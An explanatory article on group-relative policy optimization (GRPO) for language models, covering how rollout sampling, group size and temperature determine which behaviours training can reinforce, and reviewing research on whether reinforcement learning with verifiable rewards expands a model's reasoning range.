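# Rollout sampling as the source of exploration in group-relative policy optimization (GRPO)

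## How GRPO learns from a group of sampled answers

Group-relative policy optimization (GRPO) is a reinforcement-learning method for training large language models, mainly on tasks such as mathematics and programming where a computer can check the result. The model writes several answers to each problem, and an automatic check scores them. Training then makes the answers that score above their group's average more likely and the others less likely.

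Researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek published GRPO in 2024. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, a survey by Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), describes GRPO and its variants as the default in language-model training. DeepSeek still uses GRPO. In the model card for its V4 models, the company lists it among the steps that produced a set of specialist models. The technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), explains how DeepSeek then merged more than ten such specialists into one model.

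GRPO learns from whatever answers the model produces and has no separate mechanism for discovering new ways to solve a problem. What the model tries during training therefore depends heavily on how engineers set up the sampling.

### The model as a policy

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a number, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The sampler divides the logits by the temperature T, converts the results into probabilities, and draws a token according to them. At T = 1 these are the model's own probabilities. Lower temperatures shift probability toward the most likely tokens, while higher temperatures spread it more evenly.

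Entropy measures how spread out those probabilities are. For a single step it is

$$H = -\sum_{v} p(v)\,\log p(v)$$

where the sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary and p(v) is that token's probability. A model that is certain of the next token has an entropy of zero. Two tokens at 90% and 10% give about 0.33 (with natural logarithms), and two at 50% each give about 0.69. When entropy falls during training, the model's answers to a given prompt usually become more alike.

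In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule that assigns a probability to each possible action in each situation. Yang and colleagues apply this definition to language models. The situation is the prompt plus the text so far, the action is the next token, and appending that token fully determines the next situation. All the randomness therefore comes from the policy. A robot or a game-playing program can encounter something new because its environment is unpredictable, but when a model works alone on an algebra problem, the only new text comes from its own sampling.

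A rollout is one complete answer. A verifiable reward is a score that a program gives the rollout, usually 1 for a correct result and 0 otherwise. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioner's book on this kind of training, gives the examples of a maths answer that matches the known result, a code patch that passes its tests, and a search agent's reply that contains the right fact. The success rate, p, is the probability that one rollout from the current policy solves a given prompt.

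In ordinary reinforcement learning, exploration means trying actions whose value is still unknown instead of repeating those already known to earn reward. Jiang (2025), in *The Era of Exploration*, reduces the process to a loop in which the agent generates randomized attempts and training then gives more weight to the good ones and less to the bad. The loop stalls if the agent never generates a good attempt. For language models, Jiang argues, pretraining on huge amounts of text has already done most of the work of exploration, because it leaves the model with a distribution in which correct solutions are reasonably likely. The drawback is that plain sampling rarely strays far from what pretraining made likely.

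A model is less likely to sample a correct solution when the problem takes many steps. If a solution takes twenty steps and the model gets each one right 90% of the time, about 12% of its rollouts will have every step right.

### The advantage

GRPO samples a group of G rollouts for a prompt and compares each one with the others. The result of the comparison is the advantage:

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\bar r}{\sigma}$$

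Here r_i is the reward of rollout i, r̄ is the mean reward of the whole group, and σ is the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The update makes a rollout's tokens more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. When rewards are 0 or 1 and k of the G rollouts succeed, the mean is k/G and the standard deviation is √(k(G − k))/G, as Bay and Yearick (2026) show in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*.

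If correct rollouts earn a reward of 1 and wrong ones earn 0, a group of eight with two correct has a mean reward of 2/8 = 0.25 and a standard deviation of √12/8 ≈ 0.433. Each correct rollout gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.433 ≈ +1.73, and each wrong one gets (0 − 0.25)/0.433 ≈ −0.58, so the eight advantages sum to zero. Every token in a rollout gets the same advantage, so if a correct answer began with a mistake and later recovered, the update reinforces both the mistake and the recovery.

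Now suppose all eight rollouts fail. The mean reward and the standard deviation are both 0, so computing each advantage would require dividing zero by zero. Implementations avoid this by adding a tiny constant to the denominator, which makes every advantage exactly zero. The advantages are also zero when all eight rollouts succeed. Such a zero-variance group contributes no reward signal, and some versions of GRPO discard it. When rewards are 0 or 1, the model can learn about the prompt only from a mixed group, one with both successes and failures.

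### The clipped objective

The advantages then enter the quantity that training maximizes. In the form that DeepSeek first published, it is

$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{\,q,\;o_1,\dots,o_G\sim\pi_{\text{old}}}\left[\frac{S_1+\dots+S_G}{G}\right]$$

where S_i is the contribution of rollout i, averaged over its tokens t:

$$S_i=\frac{1}{L_i}\sum_{t}\Big(\min\big(\rho_{i,t}A_i,\;\operatorname{clip}(\rho_{i,t},\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big)-\beta D_{i,t}\Big)$$

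θ stands for the model's weights, q for a question, o_i for the i-th rollout and L_i for its length in tokens. The policy that produced the rollouts is π_old, a copy of the model from just before the current round of updates. The ratio ρ compares the probability that the model now gives to token t of rollout i with the probability it had under π_old. It starts at 1 and moves away from 1 as the weights change.

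The "min" and "clip" limit how far one batch of rollouts can push the model. Suppose ε is 0.2 and the advantage is positive. Once a token's probability reaches 1.2 times its old value, the term stops rising and the token gets no further push. A token that started at 50% reaches this limit at 60%, while one that started at 1% reaches it at 1.2%. If the advantage is negative, the downward push stops when the ratio falls to 0.8. The last term, D, estimates the KL divergence, which measures how far the model has drifted from a fixed reference model, and β sets the weight of this penalty.

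No term in S_i rewards novelty. Jin, Hamdaqa and Precup (2026) point out in *Exploration-Preserving Policy Optimization* that answers with equal rewards get equal advantages. In the worked group above, a correct answer would receive +1.73 whether it used the textbook method or one the model has hardly ever used. Some researchers add an exploration bonus to change this, but the standard objective contains none. Its exploration comes from the sampling specified in the subscript of the expectation, where the training run draws a question q and then G rollouts from π_old.

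Rollouts are on-policy when they come from the policy that the update is changing, and off-policy when they come from any other distribution, such as a stronger model or a much older version of the same one. Strictly, a batch stops being on-policy after the first update that uses it, but Yang and colleagues still class GRPO as on-policy because the ratio ρ corrects only for the small policy changes that build up within one round.

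### The settings of the first two papers

GRPO first appeared in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), which describes a 7-billion-parameter model for mathematics. The usual method at the time, proximal policy optimization (PPO), trains a second network to predict how much reward an answer will receive. That network is typically about as large as the policy itself. GRPO saves the memory and computation it would need by comparing each answer's reward with the group's average instead. The model's accuracy on MATH, a set of competition problems, rose from 46.8% to 51.7% after training with GRPO on about 144,000 questions.

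The rewards in that first experiment came from a trained reward model. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), which made the method famous, introduced a direct check of the answer. DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero from a pretrained base, without first training it on worked examples, and scored its maths answers 1 if they matched the reference and 0 if they did not. Its average score for a single attempt at the problems of AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. DeepSeek gave equal weight to a second reward for putting the reasoning inside the required tags, so two wrong answers could still differ in score if only one of them followed the format.

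| Setting | DeepSeekMath | DeepSeek-R1-Zero |
|---|---|---|
| Rollouts per question (G) | 64 | 16 |
| Sampling | nucleus sampling | temperature 1 |
| Longest rollout, in tokens | 1,024 | 32,768, later 65,536 |
| Training batch size | 1,024 | 512 (32 questions × 16) |
| Updates per round of sampling | 1 | 16 |
| Weight of the KL penalty (β) | 0.04 | 0.001 |

Nucleus sampling draws only from the most likely tokens, keeping just enough of them for their combined probability to reach a set threshold. DeepSeekMath makes one update per round, so the ratio ρ is always 1 at the update and clipping has no effect. DeepSeek-R1-Zero generated 8,192 rollouts at a time and split them into 16 batches, so by the last batch the model had been updated 15 times since it generated the answers.

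For DeepSeek-R1, the more polished successor to R1-Zero, the company set ε to 10 in the first stage of reinforcement learning. This limit was so loose that a token could become eleven times as likely before clipping took effect. The lower bound, 1 − 10, is negative, and a probability ratio can't be, so clipping never limited how far an update could lower a token's probability. DeepSeek explained that a low ε cuts off the learning signal for many tokens and hurts performance, while a high one risks instability. In the second stage, the company lowered the sampling temperature from 1 to 0.7 because higher values led to incoherent text.

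### Which problems, and which attempts

Jiang divides exploration into two kinds of choice. World sampling is the choice of which worlds to learn from. A "world" is one particular problem, such as a maths puzzle or a coding task. Path sampling is the choice of how to gather attempts within that problem. Both use the same compute budget, so a run may learn little from any problem if it uses nearly all its compute on new ones, or overfit if it concentrates on a few. Jiang thinks path sampling has the clearer goal, which is to reduce the model's uncertainty, although the principled methods for doing so need too much compute at the scale of language models. He doubts that world sampling has a single clean objective.

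The division between world sampling and path sampling matches the two draws in GRPO's objective, first a question and then a group of rollouts. Five design choices control those draws, and three of them belong to path sampling. Temperature changes how varied the attempts are, and group size sets how many there are. Guided or reused answers replace some of the model's unaided attempts with attempts that began from a hint, or with answers from another model or an earlier point in training. The other two choices, prompt filtering and a difficulty curriculum that orders problems by how hard they are for the model, belong to world sampling.

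Choosing questions and sampling answers are not fully separate. A filter that drops groups with zero reward variance has to sample answers before it can reject a question, so it selects questions based on their answers. If group size varies between problems, it also determines how much of the sampling budget each problem gets. A hint that contains half the solution arguably turns the problem into a different, easier one.

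To judge what any of these choices achieves, researchers need a measure of what the model can still reach, beyond what it usually does. The common one is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. For a single problem with success rate p it equals

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k$$

and the score on a benchmark is the average over its problems. A problem that the model solves once in a hundred attempts has a pass@1 of 1% but a pass@256 of about 92%. In practice p is unknown, and putting an estimate of it into the formula gives a biased result. Researchers therefore draw n answers, with n larger than k, count the c correct ones, and compute the share of all possible selections of k answers that contain at least one success:

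$$1-\binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) credits this estimator to Chen and colleagues (2021).

Pass@1 measures reliability, and pass@k at large k measures coverage, meaning how many problems the model can still solve at least once in k attempts. Zhou (2026), in *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary*, stresses that the two can move in opposite directions during training. *What Broke & Why* reports a small-scale example in which pass@1 rose by about two points while pass@64 fell by about three.

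*DeepSeekMath*, the paper that introduced GRPO, had already reported a milder version of the same pattern. Reinforcement learning improved the model's accuracy under majority voting, where the most common of K answers counts as the final one, but it did not improve pass@K. Training seemed to have made correct answers more frequent on problems the model could already solve. DeepSeek's researchers named two possible causes, one on each of Jiang's axes. They had drawn their questions only from the earlier instruction-tuning stage, and they had sampled the answers with "a naive nucleus sampling". They left testing these explanations to later work.

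## Which behaviours an update can reinforce

GRPO did not improve pass@K in *DeepSeekMath*, which is roughly what one would expect from how it samples. An update directly raises the probability of a behaviour only when some rollout contains it and scores above its group's average. With rewards of 0 or 1, how often that happens depends on the success rate p and the group size G.

### The chance of a mixed group

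A single rollout fails with probability 1 − p. If the rollouts are independent, all G of them fail with probability (1 − p)^G, so the chance that a group contains at least one success is

$$P(\text{at least one success}) = 1-(1-p)^G$$

This is pass@k with k equal to the group size. All G rollouts succeed with probability p^G. Subtracting that as well gives the chance of a mixed group:

$$P(\text{mixed}) = 1-p^G-(1-p)^G$$

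For a prompt that the model solves half the time, 99% of groups of eight rollouts contain both successes and failures. The share falls to 57% at a success rate of 90%, and it is the same at 10% because swapping successes and failures doesn't change whether a group contains both.

If the model solves a prompt once in a thousand attempts (p = 0.001), groups in which every rollout succeeds almost never occur, so the two formulas give almost the same result.

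| Group size (G) | Chance that a group contains a success | Rollouts per successful group, on average |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.8% | about 1,000 |
| 64 | 6.2% | about 1,030 |
| 512 | 40.1% | about 1,280 |

A larger group is much more likely to contain a success, but generating it takes proportionally more compute. A larger group is also slightly wasteful, because a group of 512 with one success has a fair chance of containing another, and one is enough to make the group mixed.

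For a particular behaviour, such as an unusual proof technique, p in the formulas must be the probability that a rollout both uses the technique and succeeds.

### Impossible, too rare or unrewarded

A behaviour may have a probability of exactly zero. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) cites a formal argument by Davis and Recht that methods of this family can't make progress if the base model (the model before reinforcement learning) never generates a correct answer. Taken literally, this condition rarely holds, because converting finite logits into probabilities gives every token, and therefore every possible text, some chance, as Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Invisible Leash?*. Exact zeros come from the settings used to generate rollouts. Nucleus sampling removes unlikely tokens altogether, and with a limit of 1,024 tokens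 no rollout can contain a solution that needs 2,000.

Much more often, the behaviour is possible but too rare to appear within the sampling budget. If a correct solution has a probability of one in a billion, a training run of 100,000 rollouts has about a 0.01% chance of producing it. In practice, the run won't produce the solution, although enough rollouts eventually would. Wu and colleagues therefore measure empirical support, the set of questions that a model solves at least once in a stated number of samples.

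Sometimes the model produces the behaviour but earns no reward. A promising method may fail in every rollout until the model learns a second skill that the method needs. If other rollouts in the group are correct, the failed ones get a negative advantage, so training makes the method rarer. The automatic checker may also reject correct answers. When Wu and colleagues tested a base model on a set of puzzles, it wrote fractions in a notation that the checker did not recognize and put spaces between the letters of palindromes. The remedy was to change the instructions and the checker, since more sampling would not have helped with either problem.

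### A puzzle with known probabilities

Nobody knows exactly how likely a large pretrained model is to try a given approach, so it is hard to test how rare an approach can be before RL fails to reinforce it. Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues avoided this problem in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) by training small language models from scratch on games they had written themselves.

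In the game, an obstacle such as a locked chest blocks the exit from a room, and two tools lie next to it, for example a key and a hammer. Normally the key works 80% of the time and the hammer does nothing. In a few games the lock has changed, so that the key never works and the hammer always does. Every failed attempt produces the same message, "nothing", so the player can't tell bad luck from a changed lock. If a share ν of locks has changed, the probability that this is one of them after k failures of the key is

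$$\pi(k)=\frac{\nu}{\nu+(1-\nu)\,0.2^{k}}$$

With ν = 5%, this belief rises to 21% after one failure, 57% after two and 87% after three. A player with one attempt left wins with probability 0.8(1 − π) using the key and π using the hammer. The hammer is more likely to win once π exceeds 0.8/1.8, or about 44%, so the best player switches after two failures.

Each model learned from 9 million games by a scripted player who switched with probability π(k). To make switching rare, the researchers gave most of the games to another player, who kept trying the key until it had failed four times. The share of decisions after two failures that were switches then ranged from 1 in 23 to 1 in 23,000 in the training games. The researchers then trained the models with a simple form of GRPO that has no KL penalty and does not divide the advantage by the standard deviation. The reward was 1 for leaving the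 room within a limit of four to seven moves. A standard run had 200 updates of 512 attempts each, or 102,400 in total.

Where the original games often showed the switch from key to hammer, reinforcement learning made the models choose the better option more often. After one failure, when the key is still better, the probability of choosing the hammer fell from 22% to 10%. After two failures, it rose from 56% to 77%. But when the games showed the switch in 1 of 232 decisions or fewer, none of 90 runs learned it. Training cut the hammer's small initial probability by between a quarter and a half, because choosing the key kept winning games and the hammer was rarely tried.

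The study used nine rules, each with its own obstacle and tool. Of 210 runs across all levels of rarity, 138 learned to switch for none of the rules, 53 for all nine, and only 19 for some. In the study, a run "takes off" if it learns to switch for more than half of the rules.

### Counting successful groups

Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues found that one number, calculated before training, predicts which runs take off. For each problem i they computed q_i, the probability that a single attempt by the base model switches after two or three failures and then wins. If a run shows each problem r times in groups of G attempts, the expected number of groups with at least one such win is

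$$D=\sum_i r\,\big(1-(1-q_i)^G\big)$$

The sum contains the first formula of this section, once for every group in the run. A curve fitted to 400 runs then converts D into the odds of success:

$$P(\text{take-off})=1-\exp\!\big(-\exp(-5.75+3.47\log_{10}D)\big)$$

About 10 expected successful groups give a run a 10% chance of taking off, about 35 give even odds, and about 80 give 90%.

The count explains a result that might otherwise look odd. With the same total number of attempts, larger groups did worse.

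| Problems and groups | Attempts | Runs that took off |
|---|---|---|
| Groups of 4 or of 16 | 102,400 | 9 of 10 for each size |
| Groups of 64 | 102,400 | 3 of 10 |
| 400 problems, groups of 256 | 102,400 | 1 of 10 |
| 1,600 problems, groups of 256 | 409,600 | 6 of 10 |
| The same 400 problems, each shown 8 times, groups of 256 | 819,200 | 10 of 10 |

Attempts found the hammer about equally often at every group size. With large groups, though, the successes were concentrated in a few groups, and a second success adds little when a group's update already reinforces the hammer. For example, if q is 1%, 256 attempts produce on average about 2.5 groups with at least one success when split into groups of four, but only 0.9 when they form a single group.

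The last row of the table shows that a repeated problem counts as a new group, since each repetition gives another chance to succeed. If only distinct problems counted, the expected result would have been less than one take-off in ten. The extra training steps do not explain the improvement, because the result stayed at 6 of 10 when the 1,600 problems were spread over four times as many steps.

Repeating problems helped more than the count predicts. With groups of four and the total number of groups held constant, the researchers showed each problem 1, 4, 8, 32 or 64 times. Out of 10 runs at each setting, 6, 6, 8, 10 and 10 took off, respectively. The prediction was about 6 at every setting, but it uses the base model's success rate, and the real rate rises during training. After 100 updates, the chance of a winning switch had grown about sixfold on problems that had appeared eight times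 in the run and about 2.5-fold on unfamiliar ones.

None of the 90 runs had learned the remaining switch. When it appeared at its most frequent level, 1 in 232 decisions, 15 of 20 runs learned it after the researchers increased the budget four- or eightfold. The curve predicts 15.1, but these 20 runs appear to be among the 400 on which it is based, so the close match is weaker evidence than a true forecast would be. Still, the switch was learnable and had only needed a larger budget. For a switch ten times rarer, the curve implies that a run would need about 40 times the original budget to have an even chance of learning it. Spending the budget on one continuous run also works better than restarting. When the researchers split it into 1, 2, 4 or 8 fresh starts from the base model, the number of seeds with any take-off fell from 9 of 10 to 7, 5 and 3, because each restart discarded the run's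 progress toward its first successes.

A more demanding check repeated seven of the tests under twelve variations of the training recipe, for a total of 910 runs including the original recipe. In every setting, the number of successful groups predicted take-off better than the number of successful attempts or of distinct problems solved, but the number of successful groups needed for take-off varied. Lower learning rates or a simpler optimizer required two to three times as many. A very strong KL penalty required about one and a half times as many, and so did dividing the advantage by the standard deviation, as standard GRPO does.

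### Carry-over, and the question of scale

In one run, the model never tried the hammer on a particular rule during training, yet its probability of switching on that rule rose by 93 percentage points, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's title. More generally, how often the model tried the hammer in a given situation did little to predict whether its choices there improved. That depended on whether the run as a whole improved sharply.

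Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues answer that training had reinforced a general skill, "after the default fails, try the other tool", which had succeeded often enough on other rules. A count for that one rule alone would have predicted no change. The answer is plausible, but it makes the count harder to use elsewhere, because someone has to decide which successes belong to the same skill. In the puzzle this is easy, because the nine tested rules and thirty others all follow one pattern, and the researchers wrote them. The explanation also remains a conjecture about the models' internals, which the researchers have not examined.

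The models had between 1.3 million and 85 million parameters, so the largest was about one-eightieth the size of the 7-billion-parameter models common in this research. Experiments at this scale can establish cause and effect, because the researchers could set the probability of the switch and watch the outcome change, which nobody can do with an existing large model. The group arithmetic also doesn't depend on model size. But the figure of 35 is specific to this puzzle and this recipe. Changing the model's size made no detectable difference to the threshold, yet a curve fitted to the other sizes failed to predict the results for the size left out. A large model can also usually reach a correct answer in many ways, so a group may succeed without containing the behaviour being studied.

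The researchers tested OLMo-3-7B, which has public checkpoints from several stages of its training. It won only 60% of the normal games, mostly because it made invalid moves, so they could not run the reinforcement-learning experiment on it.

### Does training add anything in large models?

For large models, researchers have mostly studied this question by comparing a model before and after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). They draw hundreds or thousands of answers from each version and see which can solve more problems.

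*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compares base and trained models by pass@k, the share of problems solved at least once in k attempts. It covers mathematics, programming and visual reasoning, using models of 7 to 32 billion parameters. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models caught up and then overtook them as k grew. On Minerva, a set of university-level science and mathematics problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about nine percentage points at k = 128. In a separate training run with groups of eight rollouts, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 steadily fell.

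Lucky guessing does not explain why base models reach right answers when they have enough attempts. Yue and colleagues read the solutions to the hardest problems that each model had solved in GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, and found at least one sound solution for 24 of the base model's 25 problems and 23 of the trained model's 25. Training with 32 rollouts per prompt instead of eight improved pass@k slightly, but the base model still scored higher at large k. Raising the trained model's temperature until its entropy matched the base model's also helped only a little. The six training algorithms that the researchers compared, including GRPO, gave similar results.

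They concluded that training makes the model better at finding solutions it could already produce, and narrows the range of those solutions. The base model also assigned high probability to the trained model's answers, which supports this conclusion, although they checked this on only two problems. Training on answers from a stronger model did extend what the model could solve, at every k they tested.

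ProRL (Liu and colleagues, 2025) reached the opposite conclusion, reporting that its trained model solved problems the base model could not. According to *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (Yao, Yu and colleagues, 2025), ProRL objects that most experiments stop after a few hundred updates, before new abilities have time to develop. ProRL therefore trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for much longer. To keep the model from settling on a narrow set of answers, it used GRPO with separate upper and lower clipping limits, filtered prompts during sampling, kept a KL penalty and periodically reset the reference model.

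Wu and colleagues, four of whom had also worked on ProRL, compared its models with the base model question by question. They drew up to 8,192 answers per question in mathematics and at least 1,024 in the other subjects. The second version of the ProRL model solved 48 questions that the base model never solved, 39 of them outside mathematics. But it failed every time on 175 questions that the base model had solved. Both models solved another 2,388. On the 2024 AIME competition problems, the base model's pass@8192 was 93.3%, compared with 83.3% for the first ProRL version.

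The same study gives ProRL some support. On three puzzle tasks, including colouring graphs with 20 nodes, the trained model stayed ahead of the base model up to the largest number of samples. On other tasks, ProRL only made the model more reliable. For example, it raised single-attempt accuracy on another graph-colouring task from 12% to 96%, but both models solved every problem when given 2,048 attempts. Formatting may account for part of the disagreement. The base model often gave answers in a format that the puzzle checker rejected, and Wu and colleagues accepted more formats than ProRL's original evaluation did.

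Losses exceeded gains for all eight trained models in the study, though both numbers were small in the models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. According to Zhou, the losses occur on problems that the base model rarely solves, which are also the problems where repeated attempts are most useful. He recommends reporting how many of these problems a trained model can no longer solve.

### The two-stage account

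Yao and colleagues tried to reconcile the two sides by working out how an average update changes a token's logit. For token v, with current probability π(v), advantage A(v) and learning rate η, the expected change is

$$\mathbb{E}[\Delta z_v]=\eta\,\pi(v)\Big[(1-\pi(v))A(v)-\sum_{u\neq v}\pi(u)A(u)\Big]$$

where u runs over all the other tokens. If advantages are differences from the policy's average reward, they cancel out across all tokens and the expression simplifies to η π(v) A(v). A token's expected gain is then proportional to how often the model already chooses it. Of two tokens with the same positive advantage, one with a probability of 50% gains 500 times as much as one with a probability of 0.1%.

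Yao and colleagues predict two stages from this. At first the model mostly samples tokens that are already likely, some good and some bad. The good ones gain probability, the bad ones lose it, and the probability of a rare but better option barely changes. If training stops here, the model has become narrower. Later, the likely good tokens approach their maximum probability. The group's average reward is now so high that when the rare option appears and earns more, the likely choice falls below average and begins to lose probability. The researchers reproduced this sequence in a simulation with three possible actions and groups of two.

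The simulation depends on the rare action earning a higher reward than the common one. If every correct answer gets a reward of 1, two correct answers to the same prompt are rewarded equally. Yao and colleagues reply that the probability ratio in the objective weights correct tokens unequally, but this seems a weak basis for a whole stage of expansion. A rare approach could still become more likely if it succeeds on prompts where the common one fails. There is also little evidence for the predicted order. When Wu and colleagues tracked a 1.5-billion-parameter model through 300 updates, pass@256 on a set of olympiad problems fell from 88.0% to 79.7%. On AIME 2025 and Minerva, the model improved midway and then lost the gains, the reverse of the prediction. A defender of the account could argue that 300 updates is still the first stage.

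### Tests from 2026

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) argue in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* that a model may have learned something new even if its pass@256 falls. If one of eight rollouts on a problem succeeds, the estimated success rate is 1/8, and pass@256 is already practically 100%. Further training on that problem can't raise its pass@256, but it can still concentrate the model on the answers it samples most. Most updates in an ordinary run go to problems of this kind. Between the 5th and 20th pass through the training data, average pass@1 on two harder benchmarks rose from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

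During ordinary training, the model began to solve some problems that the base model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, had failed in all 256 attempts, but it stopped solving a larger number of problems that the base model had solved. Chance accounts for some of these changes. If a model's ability has not changed and it succeeds only once across two sets of 256 attempts, that success has a 50% chance of falling in the second set. Five new successes after none would be much stronger evidence of a real change, since without one, all five would fall in the second set only about 3% of the time.

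In one experiment, Chen and colleagues updated the model only on groups without a single success. Standard GRPO gets no signal from such groups. The researchers scored each wrong answer −1 and did not subtract the group average, so training made the sampled answers less likely. Pass@256 rose above the base model's on both of the harder benchmarks. This qualifies the rule that training can reinforce only what succeeds. Making wrong answers less likely moves probability to all other answers, including some correct ones that the model has not sampled. But the effect is undirected and favours alternatives that were already fairly likely. The groups without a success also include many problems the model can sometimes solve. A model that solves a problem 5% of the time will fail all eight attempts in 66% of groups.

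Yao and colleagues found something similar when they trained the same base model using only the negative advantages in each group. On AIME 2025 its pass@256 reached 66.7%, compared with 46.7% after ordinary GRPO. This contest has only 30 problems, though, so the difference comes to six of them. Three studies of Qwen2.5-Math-7B show how much a result on such a small test can vary:

| Study | Training method and data | AIME 2025 pass@256, base model | After training |
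|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | DAPO, a variant of GRPO, on DeepMath-103K | 50.0% | 56.7% |
| Yao and colleagues | GRPO on MATH | 46.7% | 46.7% |
| Chen and colleagues | GRPO on MATH | 53.3% | 46.7% |

The studies disagree on whether training expanded the model's range, left it unchanged or shrank it. Even the three scores for the untrained model differ by two problems, perhaps partly because Chen and colleagues accepted a correct answer in any of a response's boxes. Larger benchmarks give steadier results. On the 500 problems of MATH-500, Chen and colleagues found that GRPO raised pass@1 from 64.5% to 77.5% but lowered pass@256 from 96.2% to 93.0%.

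Most of this evidence comes from models working without tools. In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model that could search a small collection of texts. They used GRPO on 200 questions, sampling eight rollouts per question, and then gave the model 64 attempts at each test question. Some questions required two searches in sequence, such as finding a film's director and then the director's nationality. Of 100 such questions, the trained model solved five that the base model could not and failed one that the base model solved. With a single attempt, it scored 33.5% against the base model's 36.3%, so the gain appeared only with repeated sampling. Yue and colleagues saw the opposite in mathematics, where trained models did better than their base models with a single attempt but worse with many.

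Zhai and colleagues call this a genuine expansion, but the numbers are small. If gains and losses were equally likely, a split at least as uneven as five to one would occur about 22% of the time. Questions that needed two independent searches gave the same split, and a combined result at least as uneven as ten to two would occur by chance only about 4% of the time. Mathematics problems, which were not part of the training, showed three gains and three losses. The researchers attribute the improvement to reweighting strategies that the base model already had, and they found no sign that the model had acquired a substantially new set.

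### When sharpening brings new problems within reach

Reweighting and expansion are compatible if a hard problem consists of steps that the model can already do, but not reliably. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) bases its explanation on this point. Improvements in single steps multiply over a long solution. A model that gets each of twenty steps right 70% of the time completes the solution in about 0.08% of rollouts. If training on shorter problems raises each step to 80%, the model completes the solution in 1.2% of rollouts. The chance that a group of eight rollouts contains a success rises from 0.6% to 9%, so the model can start learning from a problem it almost never solved before, although it has learned no new kind of step.

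Controlled experiments support the same conclusion. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) controlled what its models learned in pretraining and then varied the difficulty of the reinforcement-learning tasks. Pass@128 rose by up to 42% when the tasks were slightly harder than those in pretraining. There was no gain when pretraining had already covered the tasks, or when they were too far from anything the model knew. In *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025), a 1-billion-parameter model first learned the component skills separately and then trained with reinforcement learning on combinations of them. It scored 36.9% on unfamiliar combinations, compared with 10.5% for a model that had only imitated worked examples of combined tasks.

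Models seem to learn new combinations of familiar elements much more easily than new kinds of solution. In *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025), a 4-billion-parameter model learned to write programs that simulate moving objects. It earned almost no reward for a long time, then its success rate jumped to about 70% near the 200th update. Afterwards it solved 60% to 70% of tasks that combined familiar elements in ways it had not practised, up from nearly zero, but its success rate stayed near zero on tasks that needed a qualitatively different kind of motion. The long flat stretch resembles the all-or-nothing runs in the key-and-hammer puzzle, and a team that had stopped after 150 updates would probably have concluded that the task was beyond the model. Instead of waiting for such a jump, engineers can raise the early success rate by training on easier tasks first or by starting some rollouts from a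 hint.

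## Sampling temperature

The simplest way to make a model try unlikely things more often is to raise its sampling temperature. It takes no new data and almost no extra computation. If z_v is the logit of token v and π(v) is the token's probability at T = 1, its probability at temperature T is

$$\pi_T(v)=\frac{\exp(z_v/T)}{\sum_u \exp(z_u/T)}=\frac{\pi(v)^{1/T}}{\sum_u \pi(u)^{1/T}}$$

where u runs over the whole vocabulary. Temperature never changes the order of the tokens, only the size of the gaps between them. Suppose a model has three options, with probabilities of 90%, 9% and 1%.

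| | T = 0.6 | T = 1 | T = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likeliest token | 97.8% | 90% | 79.0% |
| Second token | 2.1% | 9% | 17.0% |
| Rarest token | 0.05% | 1% | 3.9% |

The rarest token becomes about four times as likely at T = 1.5 and about eighteen times less likely at T = 0.6.

### From one token to a whole answer

These changes compound because an answer may run to thousands of tokens. Suppose the rarest token is a mistake that ruins the answer, and the answer contains 100 points like this one. The chance of avoiding the mistake every time is 95% at T = 0.6, 37% at T = 1 and 1.8% at T = 1.5.

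If there is one more point, where the rarest token starts the only method that works, a successful rollout must pick that token and avoid the rarest token at each of the other 100 points. The chance of this is 0.37% at T = 1, but 0.07% at T = 1.5 and 0.05% at T = 0.6, so both raising and lowering the temperature make the discovery less likely. With only ten risky points instead of 100, T = 1.5 is better than T = 1, at 2.6% against 0.9%. Real answers are less regular than this, since many tokens are almost certain and models can recover from mistakes, but the same effect can make a temperature that helps with short answers harmful for long ones.

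Temperature also changes how many groups are mixed. If a higher temperature lowers the success rate on an easy problem from 90% to 70%, the share of eight-rollout groups that are mixed rises from 57% to 94%. If the higher temperature lowers the success rate on a hard problem from 5% to 1%, the share falls from 34% to 8%.

Many samplers also truncate the distribution, which sets the probability of some tokens to exactly zero. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most likely tokens. Top-p sampling, also called nucleus sampling, keeps the smallest set of most likely tokens whose total probability reaches p. With p = 0.95, the third token in the example can't appear at T = 1, because the first two reach 99%. If the sampler applies the temperature before truncating, the third token is still excluded at T = 1.5, where the first two reach 96%, but it survives at T = 2, where its probability is 7.4%.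 *POLARIS* (An, Xie and colleagues) reports that open-source training projects usually switch off both kinds of truncation, which leaves temperature as the main control.

### Sampling at one temperature and updating at another

After sampling, the training code recomputes the probability of every token in each rollout. It can divide the logits by the sampling temperature or leave them unscaled (T = 1). If it leaves them unscaled, the update treats the rollouts as if they were sampled at T = 1, even though the rarest token appeared four times too often. The probability ratio in GRPO's objective doesn't reveal this error, because both of its terms use T = 1 and so it still starts at 1.

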